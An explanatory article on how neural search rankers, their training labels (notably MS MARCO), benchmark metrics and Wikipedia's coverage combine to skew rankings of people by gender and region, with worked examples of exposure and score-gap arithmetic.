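# Gender and geographic skew in neural search rankings of people

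## Search rankers, their training data, and what counts as skew

A search engine ranks documents by how well each one appears to answer a query. When the documents are about people, the ranking also determines which people the searcher sees. Gender and geographic skew is the tendency of such rankings to give one gender, or people from some parts of the world, a larger share of the top positions than a stated target. The target might be equal shares or the make-up of the world's population, and the size of the skew depends on which one a researcher picks. Calling a gap skew does not imply that it is unjust. Some gaps accurately reflect history, and others come from the ranker, the model that orders the documents.

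When someone searches a few million web pages or encyclopedia articles for "famous doctor", running the best available model on every document would take far too long, so most systems work in stages. A fast method fetches between a hundred and a thousand candidates from the collection (the fixed set of documents that the system searches). A slower model, the reranker, then reorders them, and the searcher sees the first ten. On the web page for MS MARCO, its dataset for training and testing rankers, Microsoft calls this arrangement very common in the real world. Before 2018, the leading research systems still worked by matching words. By 2020, a leading system might use neural networks for both stages, according to *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021).

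### How each kind of ranker scores a page

The word-matching method is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that still serves as the non-neural baseline. It scores a document by adding up one contribution for each query word:

$$\text{score}(d)=\sum_{w}\text{rarity}(w)\cdot\frac{tf}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{dl}{avdl}\right)+tf}$$

Here *tf* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, *dl* is the document's length, *avdl* is the average document length in the collection, and *k₁* and *b* are constants, often around 1.2 and 0.75. Rare words count more than common ones. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. In a page of average length, with *k₁* at 1.2, one "doctor" adds 45% of the word's maximum contribution, and ten add 89%. A page that uses only "physician" scores nothing for "doctor".

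BM25 has no term for gender or nationality, but its results can still be heavily skewed. Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, give the example of "nurse", a gender-neutral word that tends to appear on pages that also contain female words. Exact matching on it therefore returns a disproportionately female set of results.

A dense retriever uses learned vectors instead of word counts. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020), one neural network turns every passage in the collection into a list of 768 numbers ahead of time. When a question arrives, a second network turns it into a list of 768 numbers as well. Each passage's score is the dot product of the two lists (the sum of the products at each position), and the system returns the passages with the highest scores. The document vectors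 can be stored in advance because the encoders process query and document independently, as *Efficient Neural Ranking using Forward Indexes and Lightweight Encoders* (2023) notes.

The advantage over BM25 is that different words with similar meanings can match. A question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* can find a passage that mentions only "the villain Sauron". On questions people had asked Google, Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever placed an answer among its top twenty passages 78.4% of the time, against 59.1% for BM25. It did worse than BM25 on one dataset, where people had written the questions while looking at the passage and so reused its words.

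The vectors get their positions from training. For each question *q* with a known good passage *p⁺* and a set of other passages *p⁻*, the procedure adjusts both networks to reduce

$$-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum e^{\text{sim}(q,p^-)}}$$

Training pulls the labelled passage towards the question and pushes all the others away. It doesn't explicitly target gender or country, but whatever places "bad guy" near "villain" can also place "doctor" near the words that often appeared with it in the training text. Language models already have such associations before anyone trains them to search. Rekabsaz and Schedl point out that "housekeeper" and "nurse" lie close to "she" and "woman" in widely used word vectors.

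Rerankers take the query and one passage as a single input, so the network can relate each word of one to each word of the other. *PROD* (2022), a paper on training dense retrievers, describes the usual method, in which the network produces a vector for a special marker in the input and a final layer turns that vector into a score. Processing the query and passage together is more accurate but much slower, because the network has to run again for every pair. Scoring a large collection this way is impractical, according to the survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), so rerankers score only a shortlist.

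The shortlist affects skew because a reranker can only reorder the passages it receives. If the fetch misses a doctor, that doctor will not appear in the top ten, however good the reranker is. But the reranker can still choose freely within the shortlist. If 30 of 200 fetched passages are about women, it could fill the top ten with them or include none.

Some newer systems use a general-purpose language model, like those behind chatbots, to reorder the passages. In one set-up, the prompt contains the query and a single passage and asks whether the passage answers the query. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as its next word. In another, the prompt contains a numbered batch of passages, and the model lists the numbers from most to least relevant without scoring them. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *Bias and Unfairness in Information Retrieval Systems* that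 the order of the passages in the prompt can change the outcome, and that models often favour the beginning or end of the list over the middle. A reranker that scores passages one at a time avoids this. If the fetch happens to list European men first, a language model that favours early positions may leave them there because of their position rather than their text.

### MS MARCO and its labels

Neural rankers need examples of good matches, and the usual source is MS MARCO. Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) built it by sampling queries from the logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and using a classifier to drop those that were not questions. For each question, Bing fetched web documents, software extracted passages from them, and a human editor saw about ten passages, wrote an answer and marked the passages that supplied it. The dataset contained 1,010,916 questions and 8,841,823 passages.

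The query "famous doctor" is unlike most of the questions in MS MARCO. Only 5.78% of them ask for a person, and those typically call for one specific answer. The filter did let through terse queries that amount to questions, such as "barack obama age", so a two-word query could be included, but one with hundreds of acceptable answers differs from the kind the dataset collects. A model trained on MS MARCO therefore handles "famous doctor" mostly by applying what it learned from other types of question.

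The editors' marks serve as the relevance labels, and they are sparse. Arabzadeh and colleagues count 6,980 questions in the development set, of which 94% have exactly one labelled passage and none has more than four. Editors did not have to find every good passage, or the best one. To see how much this matters, Arabzadeh and colleagues took the 5,112 questions where a neural ranker's top result was unlabelled and asked crowdworkers to choose between that result and a labelled passage. The workers preferred the ranker's result for 2,996 questions (59%).

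Missing labels affect training as well as scores. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* explains that training also needs wrong answers, which for MS MARCO come from BM25 results that no editor marked. If an editor marked a passage on Joseph Lister as the answer to a question about a famous nineteenth-century doctor, passages on Elizabeth Blackwell or Anandibai Joshi could enter training as wrong answers. Editors could mark only the passages Bing supplied, so any skew in those ten passages could pass directly into the labels, even though nothing in the process favours men by design.

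Models trained on this narrow material are common in search research because, for years, little else of its size was available. *MS MARCO* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by some of the people who run the benchmark, describes how researchers had previously tested neural rankers on private, synthetic or non-English data, and how many doubted the reported gains. In January 2019 a reranker built on BERT, a Google language model, took a large lead on the public leaderboard, and many others reproduced the result. Such models kept improving with more training examples, and MS MARCO had hundreds of thousands.

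Craswell and colleagues worried that the models might be learning quirks of the sparse labels, so that the gains would vanish under a different way of judging. They checked against a smaller set of queries for which professional assessors had graded many documents each, and large gains remained. This suggests that the gains in relevance were real, but the check did not test whether the models had also learned a preference among people. Researchers still use models trained on this data. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, include retrievers trained on MS MARCO among the five they study. Microsoft offers the data for non-commercial research only, so findings about these models apply most directly to research systems, and less surely to the large commercial search engines.

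### Scoring a ranking

The MS MARCO leaderboards use mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average over all queries of one divided by the position of the first relevant result. A query scores 1 if that result comes first and a half if it comes second. In the version that stops at ten results, a query with nothing relevant in the top ten scores zero. On the leaderboard's test questions, MRR rose from 0.167 in November 2018, for a baseline of 1990s methods, to 0.439 in September 2020.

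Where assessors have graded many documents per query, researchers prefer nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). Each result earns credit for its relevance grade, and the credit shrinks with the logarithm of its position, so a document in third place earns half the credit it would in first, and one in seventh place earns a third. Dividing the total by that of the best possible ordering gives a number between 0 and 1. Evaluation software normally treats unlabelled documents as not relevant. Neither measure accounts for whom a document is about, so a lopsided page of results can still score highly.

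Most measures of skew start with exposure, the share of searchers' attention that a document or group receives because of its positions. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, find no consensus on how to define exposure, though a common choice uses the logarithmic discount from nDCG. Suppose three of the top ten doctors are women. With that discount, they receive 20% of the exposure if they occupy the last three places and 47% if they occupy the first three. Their share by head count is 30% in both cases. If the target is equal exposure for women and men, the skew is 30 percentage points in the first case and 3 in the second.

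### World, collection, ranker

An imbalance in the results can start in the world. Universities barred women from medical degrees for most of their history, and fame has gone disproportionately to doctors in rich countries with large publishing industries. The collection can add to the imbalance because authors and editors choose whom to write about. Wikipedia, for example, has far fewer biographies of women than of men. The ranker can then widen or narrow the gap in the collection.

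Suppose women make up 30% of a reference list of notable physicians, 20% of the physicians with a biography in the collection, and 12% of the exposure in the results. The total gap from the reference list is 18 percentage points. Ten of those points are collection skew, which exists before anyone types a query, and the other eight are ranker skew.

In practice, collection skew and ranker skew are harder to separate. A formula that ignores gender need not reproduce the collection's 20%, because biographies of women might be shorter or use the word "famous" less often, and BM25 responds to both. The resulting skew could be attributed to either the texts or the formula. Rekabsaz and Schedl avoid this problem by comparing models. They acknowledge that their measures do not correct for the collection's own imbalance, but every model they test searches the same passages, so a difference between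 a neural ranker and BM25 has to come from the ranking. The comparison measures only the skew that a neural model adds relative to BM25, which is narrower than ranker skew as a whole.

Zehlike and colleagues instead divide bias by cause. Pre-existing bias comes from society. Technical bias comes from the constraints of the medium, such as having to place one of two equally good candidates above the other. Emergent bias arises in use, when searchers trust the top results and come to expect more of the same. Emergent bias spans the world, the collection and the ranker, because searchers' expectations can shape what people write and what later systems learn.

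### Which queries should be neutral

Fairness researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm is the loss of an opportunity, such as a job or a loan. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, for instance by leaving it out or stereotyping it. Much of the work on fair ranking addresses allocational harm; the people ranked in the survey by Zehlike and colleagues are applicants for education, employment or credit. Biography results mainly risk representational harm. A dead surgeon such as Joseph Lister can't benefit from a place in the top ten, but a schoolchild who sees ten European men may form a skewed idea of who becomes a doctor. Rankings of living people can cause both harms, since a surgeon who ranks well may win patients.

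Neither harm follows from imbalance alone, because for some queries gender is part of what the searcher needs. Chen and colleagues say that documents about women should come first for "ovarian cancer", but that for "how to become CEO", swapping male for female wording in an otherwise identical document should not change the ranking. Most of the queries in *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?* (Krieg et al., 2022) are neutral in this way. Each is listed with the stereotype that might appear in its results, such as male for "how to build muscles" and female for "how to easily clean at home". The test collection *Grep-BiasIR* (2022) also uses gender-neutral queries, and pairs them with documents in male, female and neutral versions.

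The query "famous doctor" passes the wording test because it names no gender, and a biography should not rank lower because its pronouns change. But real search results rank different people, who also differ in how famous they are, the quality the user is searching for.

Zehlike and colleagues describe two opposing assumptions that researchers make in such cases. Under "what you see is what you get", the recorded data measure the underlying quality well, so a ranking that follows them is fair. Under "we are all equal", differences between groups come from distorted measurement, and a fair ranking should correct for them. The second assumption suits a query like "great doctor", where recorded reputation is an imperfect proxy for skill. It suits fame less well, because being famous means being widely known, and even a perfectly accurate measure of fame would still reflect past exclusion.

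Fame also depends on the audience. A physician well known in Lagos may be unknown in Lyon, and an English-language collection determines whose idea of fame counts before any ranker runs. A mostly male, mostly European set of results for "famous doctor" could therefore accurately reflect whom English-language sources have made famous and still be a poor answer for someone who wanted to know the range of people who have earned the description.

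## Why a high benchmark score can hide skewed results

Benchmark scores don't depend on whom a document is about, so a ranker can score perfectly while placing every woman on the page below every man. A few short calculations show how much skew can go unnoticed, and under what assumptions.

### Swapping equally relevant documents

Written out for a page of ten results, nDCG is

$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} g_i/\log_2(1+i)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}$$

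where *gᵢ* is the credit for the document in place *i*. In the simplest version it is 1 for a relevant document and 0 for any other. If two documents earn the same credit, swapping them changes neither sum.

A query might have exactly ten relevant biographies in the collection, eight of men and two of women, and a ranker might return all ten. The position weight is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.30 in ninth and 0.29 in tenth, and the ten weights total 4.54. If the women come ninth and tenth, they get (0.30 + 0.29) / 4.54, or 13% of the exposure. If they come first and second, they get (1 + 0.63) / 4.54, or 36%. nDCG is 1 for all 3.6 million possible orders of the ten biographies, including these two. A random order would put the two women last one time in 45, so a single page like this is weak evidence of skew. A ranker that put women last on many such queries would show a clear pattern,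 but its nDCG would still be 1.

A query like "famous doctor" leaves more room for skew, because far more biographies are relevant than fit in the top ten. If 20 of 100 relevant biographies are about women, a top ten of only men and a top ten of only women both score 1. Women's share of exposure can therefore range from zero to 100% without changing the score.

Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, note that existing relevance measures typically ignore differences in exposure among equally relevant items. They propose that, for a given information need, equally relevant items should have equal expected exposure. A single fixed ranking always breaks this rule because it places some equally relevant items above others, so a system can satisfy the rule only by varying the order from one search to the next. In the example above, each biography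 would then receive 10% of the exposure over many searches, and the two women would together receive 20%.

The swap argument holds only when the labels are equal, and assessors often use grades. If they gave the top grade mostly to biographies of men, the best possible order would put mostly men first, and nDCG would reward the skew. The argument also fails when a ranker pushes women below irrelevant documents. *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness* (2023) works out how nDCG falls in that case. If two irrelevant pages took ninth and tenth place in the example and the women dropped to eleventh and twelfth, nDCG@10 would be 0.87, the same as if the two missing biographies were of men.

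In practice too, rankers can differ widely in relevance but barely differ in how fairly they distribute exposure. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) scored BM25 and six neural rerankers on Wikipedia articles. Relevance, measured by nDCG, ranged from 0.247 to 1.000, while AWRF, which measures how closely exposure matches a target distribution, stayed between 0.33 and 0.35.

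### One labelled passage per question

MRR, the measure used on the MS MARCO leaderboards, takes even less of the page into account. According to *The tale of two MS MARCO* (2023), it depends only on the position of the highest-ranked labelled passage, which is usually the only labelled passage. If that passage comes first, the other nine results cannot change the score, even though they receive 78% of the exposure by the weights above.

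Unlabelled passages earn no credit, even though nobody judged them wrong. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021), which describes a shared evaluation built on MS MARCO, reports that the training data have no negative labels.

Counting unlabelled passages as irrelevant is often a mistake. Arabzadeh and colleagues quote the developers of RocketQA, a dense retriever, who read the unlabelled passages that their system ranked highest and found 70% of them relevant or highly relevant. The labelled passage was not reliably the best one either. The neural ranker that Arabzadeh and colleagues tested put the labelled passage first for 1,868 questions, but crowdworkers who compared it with the runner-up preferred the runner-up for 640 of those questions, or 34%.

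For queries about people, this can turn a blind spot into an incentive. Imagine a set of questions, each with two equally good biographies in the collection, one of a man and one of a woman. The editor marked only one, and in 80% of cases it was the man's. Three rankers all place the two biographies in the top two positions but order them differently:

- A ranker that always puts the man first scores 1 on 80% of the questions and 0.5 on the rest, for an MRR of 0.90.
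- A ranker that tosses a coin scores 0.75.
- A ranker that always puts the woman first scores 0.60.

The results are equally relevant in all three cases, yet the ranker that most closely reproduces the editor's habit would score highest on the leaderboard. The 80% is invented for illustration, and a ranker could gain this advantage only if the label set were already skewed.

Some fairness measures have the same weakness because they require exposure in proportion to relevance. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) warns that under such definitions, unfair estimates of relevance lead to unfair exposure. Replacing editors' labels with users' clicks does not solve the problem, because a system collects clicks only on items it already ranks near the top.

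Denser labelling helps more, because far fewer good passages count as wrong. For the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks at TREC, an annual evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST, assessors graded more than 200 passages per query on a four-point scale. But the two sets have only 43 and 54 queries, according to *Collective Relevance Labeling for Passage Retrieval* (2022), and swapping two passages with the same grade still doesn't change the score.

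### Averages over thousands of questions

A benchmark score is an average over all the questions. Few MS MARCO questions ask for a person, so the development set would contain only about 400 of them, and the 97 densely judged TREC queries about six. If a model's MRR on the 400 fell from 0.40 to 0.20, its overall score would drop by only 0.012, and a gain of about 0.012 on the other questions would cancel the drop.

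High benchmark scores have hidden a failure of this kind in dense retrievers. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) generated plain questions, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", from 24 types of fact in Wikidata. They ran the questions through Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever and measured how often a passage with the answer appeared in the top twenty.

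| Questions | Dense retriever | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions people had asked Google | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| All 24 types of Wikidata question (average) | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| Where was this person born? | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| Who is this person's child? | 19.2% | 85.0% |

The retriever was trained on the Google questions, and anyone who looked only at the first row would have judged it clearly better. The gaps were especially large for questions about people.

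Sciavolino and colleagues sorted the names by how many Wikipedia links point to them. The dense retriever did well on the most common names and much worse on rarer ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to the difference. If women or people from some regions attract fewer links, a retriever like this may miss them more often, but the study did not break the results down by gender or country. The questions also name the person they are about, unlike a search for "famous doctor."

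Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) argue in *With Argus Eyes* that evaluation on a fixed set of queries does not reveal which entities are hard to retrieve. They instead took a large random sample of entities from Wikidata and, for each one, used the Wikipedia introductions of linked entities as queries. They then checked how often the target entity ranked in the top 50 of a pool of 800, where the other 799 had no direct link to the query. Contriever, a widely used dense retriever, ranked the target in the top 50 about 11% of the time on average, compared with 6% for random ordering. The misses were partly predictable from an entity's vector alone, before anyone ran a search.

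A Wikidata link can be a loose connection, for example between a church and an architectural style, so some of those misses may be reasonable. The sample also covers all kinds of entities, not just people. Still, the results show that a retriever can consistently miss some entities, and an average over benchmark questions would not identify them.

Averaging can hide skew even in a measure designed to detect it. Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge that their measure averages over queries and does not account for how the values are spread. The measure is positive when results lean male and negative when they lean female, so a ranker that returned only men for "surgeon" and only women for "nurse" could score close to zero.

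### Small score gaps grow at the top

So far we have treated the relevant documents as interchangeable. In practice, a ranker gives each one a slightly different score, and a small difference in average score between groups can lead to a large difference in how often each group appears in the top ten.

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives an example with six job applicants. The three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so the averages differ by 0.03. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the first three places. With logarithmic position weights, the men receive 64% of the exposure and the women 36%. Swapping the two groups would reverse those shares but lower nDCG by only about 1%.

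The effect is stronger when the page shows a small fraction of the candidates. Consider 1,000 relevant biographies, 200 of them about women. The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- Scores within each group follow a normal distribution (the bell curve).
- Both groups have the same spread.
- The average for women is 0.3 standard deviations lower.

The 0.3 gap is a hypothetical figure used for illustration. It is modest, since a randomly chosen biography of a woman would still outscore a randomly chosen biography of a man 42% of the time.

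Measure scores in standard deviations from the men's average, and let *Q(z)* be the fraction of a normal distribution that lies more than *z* standard deviations above its average. The score *c* that a biography needs to reach the top ten then satisfies

$$800\,Q(c)+200\,Q(c+0.3)=10$$

The solution is *c* ≈ 2.28. About 1.13% of the men's biographies score above it, which makes 9.0. A woman's biography has to be 2.58 standard deviations above the women's average, and 0.49% are, which makes 1.0. Women hold 20% of the relevant biographies and 10% of the top ten. The same steps for other cut-offs give these expected numbers:

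| Results shown | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| 500 | 419 | 81 | 16% |
| 100 | 87.4 | 12.6 | 13% |
| 10 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 8% |

These are averages over many such queries. Roughly a third of individual pages would have no women in the top ten, compared with about a tenth if the two groups scored alike. Every page would have an nDCG of 1, because all 1,000 biographies are relevant.

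Fox and Hill (2021), in *A Note on Over- and Under-Representation Among Populations with Normally-Distributed Traits*, prove that when two groups have different normal distributions, one group's share of the people above a cut-off approaches 100% as the cut-off rises. The group with the wider spread eventually dominates, even if its average is lower. If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher average does. In their example, two equally large groups have averages of 100 and 101 and standard deviations of 10 and 11, and the second group makes up about four-fifths of the top 0.1%.

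Other score distributions give different results. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. With Laplace scores and the same 0.3 gap, women would hold 14% of the top ten, and their share would be no lower at first place. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018) models candidates' quality with a power law, which has even heavier tails, and cites evidence that output in many creative professions follows this pattern. If a bias scales down one group's power-law scores by a fixed factor, that group loses the same proportion of its candidates above any cutoff in the tail. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size, which depends on how a particular ranker's scores are distributed.

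### Compounding imbalance in occupation prediction

For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English-language biographies from a public web crawl, covering 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which names the occupation, and trained three classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. One used only which words appeared, another used averaged word vectors, and the third was a neural network.

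The study compared women's and men's true positive rates, meaning the fraction of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly places there. In most occupations, the gender in the minority had the lower rate. The gap between women's and men's rates correlated with the share of women in an occupation at 0.82 to 0.86, depending on the classifier.

De-Arteaga and colleagues call the consequence compounding imbalance. If women are a share π of an occupation, their share of the people correctly identified is

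$$\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}_f}{\pi\,\text{TPR}_f+(1-\pi)\,\text{TPR}_m}$$

where TPR is the true positive rate for women (*f*) or men (*m*). Whenever the women's rate is lower, this is smaller than π. Among surgeons, women were 14.6% of the test biographies. The word-based classifier recognised 54.5% of the women and 71% of the men. The numerator is 0.146 × 0.545 = 0.080, and the men's term is 0.854 × 0.71 = 0.606. Women's share of the correctly identified surgeons is 0.080 / 0.686, or 11.6%, which matches the figure De-Arteaga and colleagues report.

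The loss repeats if one system passes its results to another. If a second classifier with the same two rates had processed the surgeons who passed the first, women's share would have fallen to 9.2%. Search also works in stages, but the study did not measure whether both stages lose the same people.

Removing first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" reduced the gaps but did not close them, and accuracy changed little. The correlation between an occupation's gap and women's share of that occupation remained above 0.7. A separate classifier could still guess the person's gender from the stripped text 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of the gap therefore comes from other content in the biographies, perhaps because women and men describe themselves differently or specialise in different things.

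Newer models show similar patterns. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025), a language model recognised people's occupations more often when the gender suggested by their first name matched the stereotype for the job. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, on a reduced version of the dataset. The overall gap in true positive rates between women and men was 6 points, but the root-mean-square gap across occupations, in which gaps in opposite directions can't cancel, was 28.5 points. Occupations with few examples give noisy estimates and probably inflate the larger figure, but the difference shows that a single average can hide large gaps within occupations.

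A model's accuracy does not indicate the size of its gap either. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reports results for 16 open language models on the same biographies, where the gap is the distance between the sets of occupations predicted for women and for men. One model with 47.1% accuracy had a gap of 28.3%, and another with 28.7% accuracy had a gap of 13.3%. Even a perfect classifier would have a gap, because women and men hold different jobs.

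An occupation classifier judges each biography separately and can accept any number of surgeons, but in a ranking one person can move up only if another moves down, as Zehlike and colleagues point out. Reaching the top ten is also much harder than being classified as "probably a surgeon". If the classifier's scores were normal with equal spreads, rates of 54.5% and 71% would correspond to a gap of 0.44 standard deviations. Ranking 1,000 such surgeons by those scores would give women about 5% of the top ten, compared with 14.6% of the pool. These figures are only rough, because the classifier chose among 28 occupations instead of applying one threshold, but they do suggest that an assumed gap of 0.3 is not unreasonably large.

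### What the arithmetic leaves open

A high score can hide skew, but this does not show that any particular ranker is skewed, or in which direction. A ranking can have an nDCG of 1 whether women are in the first two places or the last two. If the 0.3 gap favored women instead, they would hold about 35% of the top ten rather than 10%, and the benchmark score would be the same.

A high score does not make skew more likely. The BERT rerankers that Rekabsaz and Schedl tested had higher MRR and more male-leaning results than BM25, but the two measures did not fully correlate across all their models. A better ranker might reduce skew, for instance by finding relevant biographies of women that BM25 misses because their wording differs from the query's.

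None of the fields that Bajaj and colleagues list for MS MARCO records the gender or country of the people in a passage. Anyone measuring skew on it has to add that information first, then choose a target to compare the rankings with.

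## Who appears in the collections and in the training labels

Wikipedia is the easiest large collection in which to count people by group, because most people with an article there also have an entry in Wikidata, a linked database where volunteers record facts such as gender, citizenship and occupation. Some entries lack these facts. For MS MARCO, researchers have to infer which gender a query or passage refers to from its words.

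### Women's share of Wikipedia biographies

On 20 June 2026, English Wikipedia had 2,135,812 biographies, of which 435,186 (20.38%) were about women, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a volunteer group that writes missing articles about women. The share was 15.53% in October 2014. Women have made up 27% to 30% of the biographies added each year since 2020, but the overall share rises slowly because of the two million older articles. At the 2025 pace of about 64,000 more biographies a year, 28% of them about women, the share would take roughly 46 years to reach 25%.

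Estimates of women's share of the people on Wikipedia vary with the method used. *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* (Yunus, Chen and Demartini, 2025) reports 17.13%, based on about 740,000 people collected class by class, excluding anyone without a recorded gender. Men outnumber women in every class the paper examines except beauty queens, models and Playboy Playmates.

The total also mixes very different groups. Andrew Gray, whose 2023 work Women in Red reproduces, counted living people by decade of birth, with and without athletes:

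| Born in the | Women among all living people | Women, leaving out athletes |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 19.3% | 22.7% |
| 1960s | 23.0% | 27.8% |
| 1980s | 25.1% | 42.7% |
| 1990s | 24.5% | 50.5% |

The right-hand column is the better guide to the results for "famous doctor", because athletes can't be the reason women rank low there. The rows for older people matter more than those for younger people, because few doctors are famous by their early thirties.

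None of these counts lists physicians separately. *A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD* (Laouenan, Bhargava and colleagues, 2022) combines Wikidata with seven European-language Wikipedias to describe 2.29 million people, but it groups physicians with historians and scientists under "Academia". The public dataset keeps the keywords behind each category, so doctors could be counted. The nearest published figure, from Furl's *Ms. Categorized*, is that women are the subject of fewer than one in five English Wikipedia biographies of academics, inventors and writers.

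Laouenan and colleagues find that women's share fell to a low of 5% to 10% around 1750, then rose to between 20% (Africa) and 30% (Asia and Oceania). They attribute most of the rise to the growth of sport and culture, which they find more gender-balanced than government or academia. Gray's counts don't fit this explanation well for sport, since they imply that only 16% of living athletes born in the 1980s are women.

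### The share at the top

Women's share is lower among the best-known people, the ones a search for "famous doctor" is meant to find. Wikipedia's editors maintain nested lists of the most important topics, and Koren (2025), in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, counted the people on them. Women are 16.8% of the 14,645 people on the 50,000-topic list, 10.2% of the 1,955 on the 10,000-topic list, and nine of the 110 on the 1,000-topic list.

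Koren argues that this is what an accurate encyclopedia would look like, because the most powerful positions in history were the most closed to women. Extending the trend, he estimates that women should account for about 25% of the biographies in an encyclopedia with two million of them, which would put English Wikipedia about five points short. He calls the exercise "rather pseudo-scientific." Wikipedia's own editors draw up the lists, so the lists may share any bias in the articles.

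Links between articles can be used to measure prominence without a committee choosing who is prominent. PageRank, the formula behind Google's original search engine, ranks a page highly when other highly ranked pages link to it. *Interactions of Cultures and Top People of Wikipedia* applied it to historical figures in 24 Wikipedia language editions and found an average of 5.2 women in each edition's top 100. In *Women in blue?*, a review of recent research on Wikipedia, Bayer and Czarking0 (2026) cite a study of 237 philosophers' articles in nine editions, where the same kind of ranking placed Western philosophers disproportionately near the top. Links can also matter for search, since the dense retriever that Sciavolino and colleagues tested did much better on well-linked names than on rare ones.

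### Regions and languages

In Wikidata, 57% of people have a European country of origin, compared with 8.8% of the world's population, according to *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata* (2021). Among scientists, 71% are from Europe and 15% are from North America.

Today's world population is an imprecise baseline for a database that includes many dead people. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* provides a comparison closer in time. Of 237,000 people born between 1100 and 1900 who have biographies in at least two languages, 77.9% lived in Europe or North America, which held 18.75% of the world's population in 1820.

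Wikipedia has few African editors who could fill the gaps in its coverage. *African Science and Tech 'Missing' From Wikipedia* quotes Anusha Alikhan of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, as saying that Africa accounts for around 10% of articles and 2% of editors. Less than 1% cover science and technology.

A ranker that searches only English Wikipedia also cannot return people who have no biography there. That excludes almost a third of the 2.29 million people in Laouenan and colleagues' main database, including about 80% of the French politicians and 85% of the German ones. The main database leaves out another 570,000 people who have biographies in languages such as Japanese, Russian or Arabic but none in English or another Western language, and the ranker cannot return them either.

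The gender balance also differs by language edition. For the period after 1950, women make up about 27% of the people covered in the other Western editions but not in English, compared with 22.5% of those with an English biography.

### History, rules and editors

Researchers can separate the effect of history from that of Wikipedia's editors by taking a list of people that the editors did not compile and checking who has an article. *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* (Dolan, 2026) reports that David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar did this for every tenured or tenure-track biology professor at the 146 most research-intensive US universities. English Wikipedia had biographies of 197 of the 2,104 women (9.36%) and 278 of the 3,721 men (7.47%).

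Women are 36% of the professors on the faculty list and 41% of the professors with biographies. The collection therefore overrepresents women by five percentage points relative to the faculty list, but underrepresents them by nine points relative to an equal split.

Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar followed the same group of people, all employed in 2024, back through time. Women in the group were significantly less likely than men to have a Wikipedia biography until 2018, and the pattern reversed in 2022. Because the group stayed the same, women's exclusion from earlier generations of biology can't explain the change. Some of the women may have become more eminent in those years. But editors affiliated with Women in Red created 78 of the 163 women's biographies that date from 2015 or later, which is strong evidence that the choices of a fairly small group of editors changed the total.

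A German survey of 1,839 professors points the same way. In the study's model, women had about 40% higher odds of having a biography in German Wikipedia than comparable men (p = 0.024). The advantage appeared only in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Bayer and Czarking0, who review both studies, note that the German one did not follow changes over time, so it gives no evidence on what editing campaigns contributed.

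Both studies cover living academics in rich countries, whom volunteers can write about as soon as there are sources to cite. Many famous doctors are from the nineteenth century, and women whom medical schools turned away then had no medical careers to write about. More of the gap is therefore probably historical for physicians than for today's biologists.

Wikipedia's notability rules generally require independent sources that cover a person in some depth, so people neglected by newspapers and reference books are less likely to have articles. Editors also make mistakes in applying the rules. Donna Strickland had no page when she won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2018, because an editor had earlier judged that she did not qualify.

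Whether such mistakes affect women more is disputed. The sociologist Francesca Tripodi studied more than 20,000 biographies that editors had nominated for deletion. She concluded that editors nominated women who met the criteria more often than men who did, and that people trying to close the gap had to work "nearly twice as hard". A reviewer in The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's community newspaper, objected that a disparity shows bias only if the analysis accounts for confounding factors. For example, articles about women are newer on average, and new articles may attract more nominations whatever their subject. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) partly addresses this objection by following biographies through the whole editing cycle. It still finds that editors nominate women's biographies for deletion faster than men's, but then take longer to reach a consensus.

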